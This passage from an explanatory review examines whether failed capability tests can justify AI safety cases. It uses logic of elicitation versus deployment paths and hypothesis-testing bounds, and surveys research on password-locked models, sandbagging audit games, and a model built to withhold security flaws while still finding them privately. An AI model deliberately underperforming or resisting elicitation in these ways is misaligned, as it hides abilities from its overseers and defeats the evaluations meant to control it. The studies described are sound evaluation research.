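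The proxy tasks are "capture the flag" exercises, in which the player breaks into a practice system to find a hidden string of characters. One set tests whether the model can find flaws, and the other tests whether it can exploit them. The argument works only if a low score implies that the model would be no real help in attacking actual infrastructure. Developers can support this with expert opinion, or with experiments that measure how people of different skill levels do on the same tasks. Goemans and colleagues admit that paid volunteers may not behave like real attackers, and that evaluators under commercial pressure might pick tasks the model is bad at.

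A model with a low overall score can also still succeed at some tasks. Suppose that junior security professionals solve 40 of 100 tasks, spread evenly across topics, and that the model solves 30, including all 20 that involve web applications. The model is below the threshold overall, but it is far better than the professionals on web applications, and an attacker can choose to target one. Goemans and colleagues list a version of this problem among their "defeaters", which are reasons a claim might fail despite the evidence for it.

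The claim at the bottom of the structure is only that the system did not score higher than the junior professionals during the evaluation. Barrett and colleagues use this as an example of a claim that follows from its evidence with certainty. The next claim up is about what the system is capable of in that setting, so it extends a finding about some runs to all of them.

The link between the two is a side-claim that testers elicited as much of the model's ability as the risk model requires. Goemans and colleagues note that this could be false if testers didn't try hard enough or if the model deliberately did badly (sandbagging). They assume, without offering evidence, that these are the only important ways it could be false. Whether any amount of elicitation can put an upper limit on a capability is partly an empirical question.

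Goemans and colleagues say that completeness is perhaps the core challenge for AI safety cases, and ask how anyone would know that they had identified every relevant risk model or used enough test set-ups. They also note that their claims are all-or-nothing, although a real developer would have varying confidence in each. This matters because the argument needs every step to hold. If it has seven independent parts and the developer is 90% sure of each, the chance that all seven hold is only 48%. Barrett and colleagues calculated that a seven-part fragment of the template would need about 99.3% confidence in every part to reach 95% overall. These calculations are crude, because spelling out more assumptions lowers the result and because they leave out cases where several lines of evidence support the same claim. But they do show how heavily overall confidence depends on the side-claims.

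### A red team as inventive as the users

Earlier in 2024, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems*, had described inability arguments in a more general form. They list six premises:

- A red team, whose job is to think like an attacker, has identified strategies by which users or the AI could cause a catastrophe if nothing restricted the AI.
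- An AI that cannot do certain proxy tasks cannot carry out those strategies.
- The AI cannot do the proxy tasks, even after fine-tuning on them.
- Fine-tuning reliably brings out the AI's ability to do these tasks.
- The AI will still be unable to do them as it learns, or as people modify it, during deployment.
- The red team is "sufficiently competitive" with users and the AI at finding strategies.

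Only the premise about failing the tasks is a test result. The others extend that result to other tasks, other methods, later dates and other people. Goemans and colleagues discuss many of the same issues, but their example concerns only help given to human attackers, so they need not consider whether the model might think of a strategy that the red team missed. Clymer and colleagues do consider this, and suggest testing how well the model can plan.

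The premise about the red team turns a list of strategies into a claim about all of them. Clymer and colleagues say that red teams will inevitably miss some threats, and that developers will have to argue that the omissions don't matter much. One of their examples is scaffolding, the software built around a model to let it use tools or work through a problem in stages. A red team is unlikely to find the best scaffolding for a task, so the developer might argue that future improvements will be small, or might monitor them and reassess.

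"Competitive" is ambiguous, however, because a red team can be much better than any individual user and still lose to all the users together. Suppose that a certain trick makes the model dangerous, and that each of 50 testers has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding it, while each of a million users has only a 1 in 100,000 chance. The chance that any tester finds the trick is about 5%, but some user almost certainly will. Clymer and colleagues recognise this problem when they discuss whether a model can be trusted to behave well, warning that evaluators may put less effort into finding jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's training) than users collectively do. The same problem applies just as much to inability.

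### Why the argument needs two trees

In any one tree, AG not-EF d (the capability never becomes reachable) is equivalent to AG not-d (the harm never happens). These are the obvious formulas for the two claims, but a developer who wants to make the claims separately can't do so with them. By duality, not-EF d means the same as AG not-d, so AG not-EF d means AG AG not-d. The second AG adds nothing, as *The model checking fingerprints of CTL operators* (2015) also records. The formulas are equivalent because if d happens on some path, it was reachable from the start of that path, and if d is reachable from some point, it happens on some path.

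A single tree therefore can't describe a system that is capable of harm but safely contained. Clymer and colleagues compare an AI to a robber who might steal a diamond. In an inability argument, the robber is a baby, while in a control argument, the robber is in jail. If the tree includes the locked jail, "the diamond is never stolen" is true on every path in both cases. Showing that the jailed robber could take the diamond if somebody opened the door requires another tree, in which opening the door is a possible move.

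For AI systems, the other tree consists of elicitation paths. Clymer and colleagues define inability as being too weak to be dangerous even if the developer published the model and removed all restrictions. A claim of inability is therefore AG not-d over the elicitation paths, while a claim that the released system is safe is AG not-d over the deployment paths. Each claim can be true or false, so there are four possible combinations.

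| On elicitation paths | On deployment paths | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| d never happens | d never happens | The model is unable to cause the harm |
| d can happen | d never happens | The capability exists, but something prevents users from reaching it |
| d can happen | d can happen | The released system can cause the harm |
| d never happens | d can happen | Users have a move that testers lacked |

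If every deployment path is also an elicitation path, the combination in the last row is impossible, and inability guarantees safety. A standard theorem in model checking, stated precisely in *Practical Abstraction for Model Checking of Multi-Agent Systems* (2022), gives the general condition. A larger system "simulates" a smaller one if it can copy whatever the smaller one does. Each starting state of the smaller system needs a counterpart in the larger one where the same relevant facts are true, and each step the smaller system can take needs a matching step that leads to another pair of counterparts. Every claim that quantifies only with A and is true of the larger system is then true of the smaller one. For example, if AG not-d is true of the larger system, it is also true of the smaller one, because the larger system could copy any path to d.

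The guarantee also holds when capability is defined with a budget and a threshold. The best success rate in a set of strategies is at least as high as the best in any subset. So if no strategy available to testers reaches d with probability at least t, and users have no strategies that testers lack, no user's strategy does either.

An existential claim, which says that some path exists, can be true of a simplified system but false of the real one. Engineers often simplify a large system by grouping its states together, which adds paths that the real system doesn't have. *The Modal Logic of Abstraction Refinement* (Piribauer and Zschuppe, 2026) gives the example of a counter that goes up or down by one at each step. The counter can reach zero in three steps in a coarse picture but not in a more detailed one. Piribauer and Zschuppe note that when a simplified system has a path that breaks a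 safety rule, no immediate conclusion follows about the real system.

A tester who succeeds after removing the safeguards has refuted the claim that the model lacks the capability, but has not shown that the deployed system is unsafe. Engineers who find a bad path in a simplified version of a system often add detail around that path to check whether it is still possible. A developer could similarly list the steps that led to the tester's success and check which ones users can take. If the tester needed only an unusual prompt, and the deployed system would accept it, that system is dangerous too. If the tester had to fine-tune the model, and the developer keeps the weights secure and does not offer fine-tuning, the system may still be safe. The developer then needs a different argument, based on its security and safeguards rather than the model's inability.

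Often nobody will know whether users can make a particular move. Piribauer and Zschuppe mention a type of diagram that could help, which uses separate arrows for steps a system may be able to take and steps it definitely can. Applying this to a safety case would mean listing the moves users might have separately from those they certainly have. A developer arguing that d never happens would have to include every move on the first list, while a critic proving that d can happen could use only moves on the second. If d could be reached only through a doubtful move, neither could establish their claim until someone settled whether users had that move.

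### When users can do something that testers could not

Testers who can remove safeguards may still lack some of the users' options. A released product can include web search, a memory of earlier conversations or the ability to run code, and a test of the bare model might have none of these. Leaving out these tools removes paths from the test, even though removing the safeguards adds others. The theorem applies only if testers have the whole product and can switch parts of it off.

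Attackers can also have resources that evaluators lack. Goemans and colleagues give the example of a state with a private database of software vulnerabilities, which could fine-tune a model on better examples than any evaluator has. Suppose that fine-tuning on this database is the only way to make a particular model dangerous. Even if the testers could try every prompt, tool and public dataset, they would never see d. AG not-d would be true on all the elicitation paths and false on the deployment paths. More tests of the same kind would not help, because the dangerous path lies outside the set the testers draw from.

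Whether this matters depends on how the developer releases the model. If the weights are public, the state can fine-tune the model freely. If they stay on the developer's servers, the state would need to steal them or use a fine-tuning service. Publishing the weights also commits the developer to a claim about the future, since nobody can recall the copies when a better method appears. Clymer and colleagues point out that step-by-step reasoning (chain-of-thought) substantially increased what language models could do, and that such advances will probably continue. Their fallback is to monitor progress and withdraw a model in time, which only a developer with secure weights can do.

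Goemans and colleagues try to match the testers to the attacker. They define elicitation as inadequate if it falls short of what the attacker in the risk model could foreseeably do. This is close to the theorem's condition, applied to one attacker at a time, except that it leaves out anything unforeseeable. Their definition of a "realistic setting" is looser because it covers practical and typical ways of enhancing a model, which would leave out an attacker with an untypical method.

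Barrett and colleagues tried to estimate how serious the template's defeaters are by polling 50 simulated experts, all copies of GPT-4o mini playing different roles. The panel gave the problem of attackers' private data a probability of 73%, the highest of the eight defeaters, and gave a scheming model getting past fine-tuning 19%. These figures deserve little weight because agreement among copies of one small model is hardly independent confirmation. They are at least consistent with the logical analysis, in which missing moves are a central weakness of the argument.

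### Results close to a threshold

Tests probably can't cover everything users might do, so both papers rely on a margin of safety instead. Clymer and colleagues suggest testing models on easier versions of a dangerous task to see how far they are from being able to do the real one. They are confident that GPT-2, a language model from 2019, would not cause a catastrophe, even though nobody has tried every way of using it.

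Suppose that a model becomes dangerous when it can score 60% on a set of tasks, and that a method unknown to the testers would add 15 percentage points. A model that scored 20% in testing could really score 35%, so the developer would still be right to conclude that it isn't dangerous. The same oversight would make that conclusion wrong for a model that scored 50%, because it could really score 65%.

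In its commentary, the AI Security Institute considers the template a good argument for systems with low enough capabilities, but says that confidence in the argument should decrease as results approach the threshold. Near the threshold, it matters more whether the tests measure the real capability, whether the threshold is in the right place and whether the model is sandbagging. Reporting only that a model "did not reach the threshold" leaves out how far below it the model was, which is the most useful part of the evidence.

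Even with a margin, the developer still has to make a universal claim, which is that no move the testers missed would have added more than a certain amount. This is much easier to support than the claim that testers tried everything, because past gains from scaffolding and fine-tuning give some idea of how large the next one might be. The main danger is a sudden jump. Goemans and colleagues suggest tracking how performance grows with model size, which may give some warning.

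The Institute expects developers of more capable systems to need arguments about safeguards as well, but these do not remove the difficulty either. Clymer and colleagues' control argument has to show that neither users nor the AI can evade the safeguards, and they propose to do this with the same structure of red teams, proxy tasks and elicitation. The developer's claim covers only deployment paths, which are a smaller set, but it must still hold for all of them.

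Clymer and colleagues rate tests of dangerous capabilities as potentially strong evidence, but as weak in "scalability", meaning how well an argument will hold up for more powerful systems. They think an AI that could automate half of all cognitive work in a large economy would probably have some of the dangerous capabilities being tested for. If so, an inability argument for that system would be false.

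### What safety engineers object to

Feakins and colleagues, who work on safety assurance at the University of York, think that people who write AI safety cases use the name of an engineering method without following enough of the method itself. One of their examples is the template's claim that the system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks. The template cites evidence directly for this claim, with no argument to explain how the evidence supports it.

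The criticism is fair, and the problem looks worse when the claim is put into logical form. The evidence is monitoring for new kinds of attack, a procedure for revising the safety case and an emergency plan for taking the system offline. At best, this shows that the developer will respond if a novel attack appears, which has the form AG(attack → AF withdrawn). A system can satisfy that formula and still assist a novel attack every month. "No risk of novel attacks" is a much stronger claim, and Goemans and colleagues say that developers may be unable to foresee the relevant risks.

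Barrett and colleagues had already tried to fill in the missing argument, using invented details. In their version, monitors will detect a novel attack within one day, staff will revise the safety case within five more, and the system will be offline a day later. They then claim that an AI-enabled attack would not do more than $1 billion of damage in those seven days, because no novel attack in the past has done so. This claim is better because it puts a limit on the harm instead of denying that it can happen, but it is also easier to challenge. An executive might delay the shutdown, an attacker might escape detection for months, and past attacks by people may be a poor guide to what an AI could do in a week. Readers can see these gaps because the argument is written out, which supports Feakins and colleagues' view that authors should do this.

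They object more broadly that AI safety cases concentrate on the decision to deploy. In other industries, engineers start the safety case when they start designing the system and maintain it until they retire it. An aircraft engine is safe because of decisions that engineers made throughout its development, and "not because when planes are tested they do not crash". They say a developer who builds a model, tests it, finds nothing wrong and declares it safe would not meet the standards of any other safety-critical industry. The result could be "paper safety", a document that merely confirms what its authors had already decided.

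Goemans and colleagues never meant the template to be a whole safety case, which partly answers the objection. They restrict it to deployment decisions and one kind of risk, and the AI Security Institute says a full case would also cover matters such as staff training and the organisation's safety culture. Feakins and colleagues acknowledge that the testing methods are rigorous and think they could be an important part of a wider evaluation.

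A further reply is that the model's history would not matter if the universal claim about elicitation paths were established, because a model that cannot cause the harm on any path is safe in that respect, however careless its developers were. But this reply is of limited help, because tests alone do not establish the claim. An engineer can usually explain why a part will not fail, and that explanation covers untested conditions. The template records failed tests and gives some reasons to think the testers were thorough, but it does little to explain why the model should lack the capability.

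Evidence from development could supply part of that explanation. Feakins and colleagues mention changing a model's initial training to limit what it learns about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A low score on one test would be stronger evidence of inability if the developer had removed the relevant material from the training data, because there would be a reason to expect low scores on other tests too. This may work less well for cyberattacks, since a model that is good at ordinary programming has already learned much of what it needs for them. Feakins and colleagues also don't offer a way to prove the universal claim outright. They expect formal methods, which include model checking, to struggle with general-purpose neural networks.

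Feakins and colleagues also object to Clymer and colleagues' proposal that outside experts write a "risk case" against the developer's safety case. The idea comes from Charles Haddon-Cave's inquiry into the 2006 loss of a Nimrod, a British military aircraft. Feakins and colleagues reply that Haddon-Cave meant risk cases to replace safety cases, not to accompany them, and that the Ministry of Defence considered and rejected the idea. Even so, branching-time logic gives some support to the proposal, because a single path is enough to refute the developer's claim. People whose job is to find such a path are more likely to look for moves that the developer's testers did not consider.

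## Locked and fine-tuned models: how far a failed elicitation counts as evidence

An inability argument has to infer, from testers' failure to get a model to do a task, that no one could get it to. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, argue that tests alone cannot justify this inference. Completing a task puts a lower bound on a model's capability, but failing one does not put an upper bound on it, because nobody has a principled way to tell whether testers have elicited the model's best performance. Further training, new tools or a new way of interacting with the model might enable it to succeed.

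In one of their examples, GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of the buffer overflows (a common type of memory error) in the CyberSecEval 2 benchmark. With better scaffolding from a later project, Naptime, the same model exploited 71% of them on the first attempt and all of them when it could try repeatedly.

Capability, as defined earlier, depends on the best strategy available. Testers who have tried ten methods know only the best of ten results. An eleventh method could raise that best result but not lower it, so the result is a lower bound on capability even without any sampling error.

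Safety cases rarely offer proof, but Barnett and Thiergart say a failed elicitation is not even strong evidence of inability "on its own". The qualification matters because a failure is good evidence if the testers would probably have found the ability had the model had it. Suppose a developer thinks a model is equally likely to have or lack an ability. A failed elicitation lowers the chance that the model has it to about 5% if the testers' methods would miss the ability 5% of the time, but only to about 44% if they would miss it 80% of the time. So it would help a great deal to know how often elicitation misses abilities that models have.

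### Giving testers an advantage

One reply to Barnett and Thiergart is that testers need to discover only as much as users will, which is what Clymer and colleagues asked of their red team. Developers can help by giving testers what users lack, such as a version of the model that does not refuse, or permission to fine-tune it.

Barnett and Thiergart accept this in principle for misuse by people. Testers would have to be better than attackers at finding dangerous uses, which is more realistic against amateurs than against states. The developer would also have to keep the weights secure, since a thief would gain the same advantages as the testers. Barnett and Thiergart think current evaluations fall short of this standard. They don't extend the concession to an AI system that acts on its own, because it might use abilities that no human had managed to bring out.

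Testers who are allowed to fine-tune a model have more methods available than users do, but they still try only a few of them, so this advantage alone doesn't show that users would also fail. If one method dominated the users' methods, meaning that it did at least as well as every one of them, a low score with that method would put a ceiling on the score from any of the users' methods.

Fine-tuning is the natural candidate for a method that elicits every ability users could elicit. Testers adjust the model's weights until correct answers to an ordinary request become more probable, rather than searching for a prompt that brings out the ability. In ordinary models, it is hard to study whether fine-tuning elicits that much, because nobody knows their full abilities.

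### Hiding an ability in order to look for it

Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, got around this by deliberately hiding abilities in models. They trained language models to do a task well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. The password stands in for a prompt that some user might know but that testers would never guess. It also let the researchers see what the model could do, so they could compare that with what they recovered without the password.

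They count a model as having a capability if some "reasonable" prompt brings it out, meaning a prompt that does not itself supply the capability. In a translation test, for example, a prompt that includes a French–English dictionary would not count. This is an existential claim about prompts, and they note that it is difficult to show that no such prompt exists.

The main tasks were programming, mathematics, multiple-choice questions and explaining errors in code. On tasks with long answers, fine-tuning on a single correct demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance, while multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred demonstrations. Demonstrations from one branch of mathematics also unlocked performance in the others, and fine-tuning could even unlock abilities that the researchers had hidden behind a different password.

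Fine-tuning matched the password only when the demonstrations were good and the model could imitate them. When explaining errors in code, fine-tuned models stayed well below the level that the password unlocked, probably because they could not imitate the reference explanations well. Demonstrations from a weaker model, Llama 7B, raised the locked models above Llama's own level but often left them far below what the password unlocked. Greenblatt and colleagues say that this weakens the conclusions of evaluations such as Anthropic's for Claude 3, which used demonstrations from an earlier Claude.

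Sometimes there are no good demonstrations. Barnett and Thiergart give the example of a model that could find a kind of security flaw that no human has identified. If testers can still recognise a success, they can use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model's own correct answers. This recovered most of the hidden ability in programming and in explaining errors. It did worse in mathematics, where the locked model was imitating a very weak one and so hardly ever produced a correct answer to reward. One procedure generated 640 answers in each of 50 rounds, or 32,000 in total. If a locked model answered correctly once in a million attempts, a run of that size would have only about a 3% chance of producing any correct answers.

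The locks may also have been unusually easy to break, because the researchers added them at the end of training. In a toy experiment, small models that had learned to hide an ability from the start of training needed two to four times as much data to unlock, though still only a small amount. The researchers also did not try to make any model resist fine-tuning.

In *The Elicitation Game* (2025), Hofstätter, van der Weij and colleagues strengthened the password lock by combining it with another training method, circuit breaking. Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues report in *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) that the resulting model withstood prompting on programming tasks but not fine-tuning. In *Exploration Hacking* (2026), Jang, Falck and colleagues likewise report that fine-tuning was generally the most effective of the techniques Hofstätter and colleagues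 compared. A safety case that rests only on failed prompts therefore has a serious gap, even if the testers tried many prompts.

### Testing without knowing what is hidden

Greenblatt and colleagues knew that their models had hidden capabilities. The UK AI Security Institute made the test more realistic by not telling its testers which models did (Taylor, Black and colleagues, *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, 2025). One team prepared five models, two of which scored below their real ability on at least one test, and a second team had to identify those two.

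The second team had 160 person-hours but was not allowed to train the models, and it classified only one of the five correctly. It cleared one of the underperformers, Cedar, and was more than 90% confident that each of the three honest models was concealing ability, although the game's scoring rules probably encouraged exaggeration. One honest model, Yew, was a copy of a small Llama model with extra layers that did nothing. Its failures were genuine, but the team was 95% confident that they were deliberate. The testers were therefore no better at recognising real inability than at recognising concealment.

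The team then received another 80 person-hours and permission to fine-tune. It now classified two of the five correctly, which was still a poor result, but the fine-tuning itself worked much better than one would expect from that score. One correct demonstration was enough to restore Cedar's full performance. The other underperformer, Oak, held back only on hacking exercises. The team could have used the same treatment on Oak but ran out of time. After the game, Taylor and colleagues found that it raised Oak's score on those exercises by 35 percentage points.

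The choice of training task made a large difference. Training Cedar on a science question improved its hacking score by 17 points. Oak's hacking score did not improve after training on other tasks, even when its score on the training task went up. This is a problem for inability arguments, which rely on proxy tasks.

Training the models to stop refusing did not help with either underperformer, and scores on most tests fell. Giving testers a version without refusals is one of the most common proposals, but it helps only if refusals are the obstacle.

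Fine-tuning also improved some of the honest models. Their scores at noughts and crosses rose to nearly 100% in most cases, because the computer opponent always played the same way and a model could copy the winning moves from the demonstration. This makes concealment harder to detect, but it matters less for an upper bound, where an overestimate errs on the side of caution. Taylor and colleagues recommend that, for now, developers train models on the tests to remove any underperformance rather than wait for a reliable way to detect it.

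The researchers caution that this result may not generalize. Both underperforming models in the main game came from the same original model, the tests had clear right answers, and a model that underperformed for reasons of its own might be harder to unlock than one locked with a password.

### A model that resists fine-tuning

By October 2026, Finke and colleagues had built a model that was much harder to unlock. When asked to find security flaws in code, it reports only those that a weaker overseer would also find. In its private reasoning, which testers cannot see, it still identifies the flaws it withholds about as often as the original model does, so it has not lost the ability.

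The table gives the percentage of the harder flaws that three models reported under different methods. The password-locked model is the researchers' own version of the 2024 design.

| Method | Original model | Password-locked model | Resistant model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A plain request | 71.2 | 0.7 | 0.0 |
| Ten rounds of questioning by another model | 76.5 | 39.2 | 0.0 |
| 64 steps of fine-tuning on unrelated conversations | 32.0 | 31.4 | 3.3 |
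| Two steps of fine-tuning on a weaker model's answers to the task | 23.5 | 61.4 | 7.8 |

Testers who used only prompts would have given the model a score of zero, although it could find most of the flaws. Testers who fine-tuned it for 64 steps would have seen very little of this ability. With up to 384 steps on unrelated conversations, the model reported at most 14% of the harder flaws, but at 512 steps this rose to 40%. Longer training made it incoherent, so only a fairly narrow range of training lengths was useful.

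In the column for the original model, which had no hidden abilities, fine-tuning cut the score by more than half because the training damaged the ability it was supposed to reveal. Fine-tuning does not always do better than a plain request, so testers should report the best score from any method, including the simple ones, and not assume that the most powerful method gave the highest.

Finke and colleagues do not claim that their model would withstand every method, because "no method gets this model to succeed" has the same logical form as an inability claim and is just as hard to establish. They also designed the model's resistance knowing which kinds of attack it would face. Their result proves that a model can have an ability that a varied set of elicitation tests fails to reveal, but not that this happens with any ordinary model.

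Researchers are still publishing new elicitation methods. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) introduced one in November. The researchers studied attention heads, the components of a language model that move information between different parts of a text. When they told four models to answer questions wrongly, some heads became less closely connected to the group they normally worked with. Switching off the heads that changed most recovered more of the suppressed performance than switching off the same number at random. When the models were answering honestly, switching them off lowered performance by at most 1.25 percentage points. The researchers found these heads by comparing each model's honest behaviour with its dishonest behaviour, and a tester who does not know whether a model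 is underperforming may not have both. Even so, a developer who had tried every published method in October would have had another to try in November.

### OpenAI's worst case for gpt-oss

Unlike the researchers in these experiments, OpenAI faced a real decision about whether to release a model in August 2025, when it planned to publish the weights of gpt-oss. Anyone would be able to fine-tune the model, so testing only the released version would reveal little about what users could do with it. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI tried to make the model as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity before releasing it.

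OpenAI explicitly assumes an attacker who has technical expertise, good reinforcement learning systems, the ability to collect specialised data, and millions of dollars to spend on computing, but who could not train a comparable model from scratch. It used its own best training methods to imitate this attacker.

First it trained the model to stop refusing. The released model had scored zero on one set of biology questions because it would not answer them. The fully fine-tuned version exceeded the experts' score of about 20%. Removing refusals made a great difference here, unlike in the AI Security Institute's game.

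OpenAI then used reinforcement learning to improve the model's skills. It compared the results with o3, a model with unpublished weights that it had judged to be below the "High" capability threshold. In biology, the fine-tuned gpt-oss was one point ahead of o3 on one internal test and behind on the others. On four tests by an outside organisation, SecureBio, the two performed similarly on average. In cybersecurity, training on 264 practice challenges raised scores on professional-level challenges only slightly, by an amount that could be noise, and neither model could complete an attack on a simulated network without hints. Several other methods, including fine-tuning on successful examples, added no more than four percentage points. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that the model did not reach "High"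 in either field, even after this training.

This is much better evidence than a failed prompt. Few attackers at the time could have trained the model better than OpenAI did, and Wallace and colleagues also looked into why the model failed. In the hacking tests it managed its time badly, struggled with its tools and gave up too soon on promising approaches. These general weaknesses had survived extensive training, so there was some reason to expect that more hacking practice would not remove them. The cyber inability template has little explanation of this kind.

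OpenAI's evidence doesn't cover every method. Wallace and colleagues list ways in which they may have underestimated the model: their training data was small and incomplete, their scaffolding was simple, and someone might restore knowledge that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training. People with the weights could work on all three. Another weakness is that the comparison with o3 is between two lower bounds, so the model with the lower best observed score could still have the higher true ceiling. OpenAI's judgement that o3 was below the threshold also depended on tests that o3 had failed.

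Reinforcement learning can also fail because the model never produces a success to reward, as Greenblatt and colleagues found. Jang and colleagues trained models to resist reinforcement learning in this way, including in a set-up based on OpenAI's biology tests. Supervised training on correct examples quickly restored the hidden performance, in one case raising accuracy from 80% to 98% in ten steps. OpenAI's results do not look like this kind of resistance, because gpt-oss improved substantially under reinforcement learning in biology, and in cybersecurity it gained little from supervised training either.

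Wallace and colleagues fitted a curve to their results and estimated that gpt-oss would solve 75% of the professional-level challenges at least once if given 367 attempts at each. They thought this many attempts might be practical for someone searching published code for flaws, but would probably deter an attacker trying to stay unnoticed on a live system. Whether gpt-oss has the capability therefore depends on how many attempts the attacker can make.

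### Gains from tools, prompts and longer runs

OpenAI's admission about simple scaffolding matters because tools and prompts have sometimes greatly improved models' performance. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, tried to measure such gains on a common scale. If a model trained with compute C and given a new tool performs as well as a model trained with compute C′ would without the tool, the tool's "compute-equivalent gain" is C′/C.

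Most of the techniques that Davidson and colleagues surveyed improved performance by more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and some by more than a twentyfold increase would have. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% of the original training. Toolformer, a small model that learned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools, beat GPT-3 on tests of facts, mathematics and dates, although GPT-3 had used about 20 times as much compute in training. Davidson and colleagues took their figures from other people's experiments and were not highly confident in the individual figures. Many of the gains were also specific to one kind of task. They suggested a "safety buffer" to allow for gains from these techniques.

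These figures are now mainly of historical interest. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026) reports that elaborate hand-built scaffolding adds little to today's strongest coding agents and often makes their results worse. The proposed explanation is that developers now train models to plan, use tools and recover from mistakes, which scaffolding used to do for them. If so, a test with a simple set-up should miss less of what a model can do than it did in 2023, at least for the strongest agents.

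But a simple set-up can still miss much of what a model can do if it stops the model too soon. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, tested up to 12 frontier models on seven benchmarks, with token budgets 10 to 1,000 times larger than usual. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, they allowed five million tokens per attempt, compared with about 64,000 in typical published evaluations. The models could also summarise their earlier work and submit new answers. Performance on several benchmarks, including cybersecurity ones, kept improving well beyond the usual budgets. Newer models usually scored higher at large budgets, so a test with a fixed budget may understate each new generation's capabilities by more than the last's.

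McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting performance as a curve over the whole range of budgets, which is more useful for a safety case than a single score. If the curve has levelled off well below the danger threshold, a larger budget of the same kind will probably not change the result. If it is still rising where the test ends, the developer has no basis for a claim about anyone with a larger budget. Even a flat curve is not conclusive, because the set-up may be limiting the model. McFadyen and colleagues deliberately used simple methods and describe their results as a lower bound on what such methods can elicit.

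Scaffolding also still seems to help weaker models, especially when a stronger model writes it. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), scaffolds written by stronger models raised GPT-5.4-mini's scores far more than scaffolds it wrote for itself. The best ones turned regularities in the benchmark into explicit rules, and some used ordinary programs to work out answers. Greenblatt and colleagues might say that such a scaffold supplies part of the capability, like the dictionary in the translation test. That objection is reasonable if the question is what the model itself can do, but it matters less to a safety case, because a user with both the model and the scaffold can do the task. OpenAI could not have tested gpt-oss in 2025 with scaffolding written by a 2026 model, but anyone with the weights can do so now.

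## A statistical test for absence: what a limited number of runs can show

Testers can try even the best method of eliciting a capability only a limited number of times. If a model succeeds on average once in a thousand attempts, and testers make a hundred, it will usually fail all of them. Testers can calculate exactly what a given number of failures shows about the method they used, but no formula gives the chance that a better method exists.

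*When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* (Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, 2026) treats absence as a one-sided hypothesis test. Someone first chooses a threshold p₀, the success rate at which the capability would matter. The testers assume that the model's true rate p is at least p₀, and they conclude that p is below p₀ only if their results would be very unlikely under that assumption. For one fixed strategy, this conclusion is the "absent" half of the definition with a budget and a threshold.

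The starting assumption determines who benefits from a weak test. Researchers usually assume that there is no effect and look for evidence against this. If a developer does the same with a dangerous capability, a small test will be easier to pass than a large one, because it will rarely produce enough evidence to reject the assumption. If testers instead assume that the capability is present, a test that is too small cannot clear the model. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026), which covers experiments on how much AI helps people do harm, similarly recommends that researchers not just report "no significant difference" but also check that any effect lies within limits they set beforehand.

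### Zero successes in n runs

Suppose that runs are independent and that each succeeds with probability p. The chance that all n of them fail is (1 − p)^n. At the usual standard of 95% confidence, a clean result excludes every rate that would have produced it less than 5% of the time. The highest rate left open therefore satisfies (1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, and ln 0.05 is about −3, so the bound is close to 3/n. Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three.

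After 100 runs without a success, the 95% upper confidence bound on the success rate is 2.95%. At that rate, the chance that another 100 attempts would all fail is 5%, so the chance of at least one success is 95%. Over 1,000 attempts, a success would be almost certain. A clean test therefore does not rule out a high probability of at least one success in a deployment of the same size.

| Success rate to exclude | Clean runs needed |
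|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 1 in a million | About 3 million |
| 1 in 10^13 | About 30 trillion |

The rate in the last row was derived earlier from Buhl and colleagues' limit on catastrophes, assuming users make a million serious attempts a year.

Published safety tests are far smaller than the last two rows require. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) reviewed eight, the largest of which had 2,100 items. AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful requests, gives a bound of 0.57% on the rate of harmful answers if the model answers every request harmlessly. A model that gives a harmful answer to one request in a thousand would still answer all 520 harmlessly 59% of the time.

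Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied their test to published data and found that several widely cited negative results came from too few trials to support the policy claims attached to them, though this does not mean that the models had the capabilities. For instance, a model with a success rate of exactly 1% has a 37% chance of failing all 100 runs, so even 100 failures would not be enough to conclude that a model's success rate is below a 1% threshold.

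The 5% standard is a convention, and Kaur suggests basing the standard instead on how bad each kind of error would be. A regulator might think releasing a dangerous model is 100 times as bad as delaying an acceptable one, and initially consider two harm rates equally likely, one half the other. This regulator should allow a release only if the results are at least 100 times as likely under the lower rate as under the higher one. That takes 915 clean trials to distinguish 1% from 0.5%, and 92,097 to distinguish 0.01% from 0.005%.

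Kaur uses such figures to defend benchmarks against critics who call them nearly worthless. A clean AdvBench result favours a failure rate of 0.5% over 1% by a factor of about 14, but it favours 0.005% over 0.01% by only about 3%. The defence therefore works for common kinds of harm but not for catastrophic misuse, where safety cases most need help.

### Allowing for a few successes

A test that allows no successes can fail a model whose true success rate is well below the threshold. If the threshold is 1% and the true rate is 0.1%, the model has a 26% chance of succeeding at least once in 299 runs and so failing the test. Testers can make this less likely by doing more runs and allowing a small number of successes. All three plans in the table have at most a 5% chance of passing a model whose rate is 1% or higher.

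| Plan | Chance of clearing a model with a true rate of 0.1% |
|---|---|
| 299 runs, no successes | 74% |
| 473 runs, at most one success | 92% |
| 628 runs, at most two successes | 97% |

The right-hand column gives the plan's power at a rate of 0.1%. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi calculate power curves, which let a developer see before testing whether a plan has a reasonable chance of reaching a conclusion.

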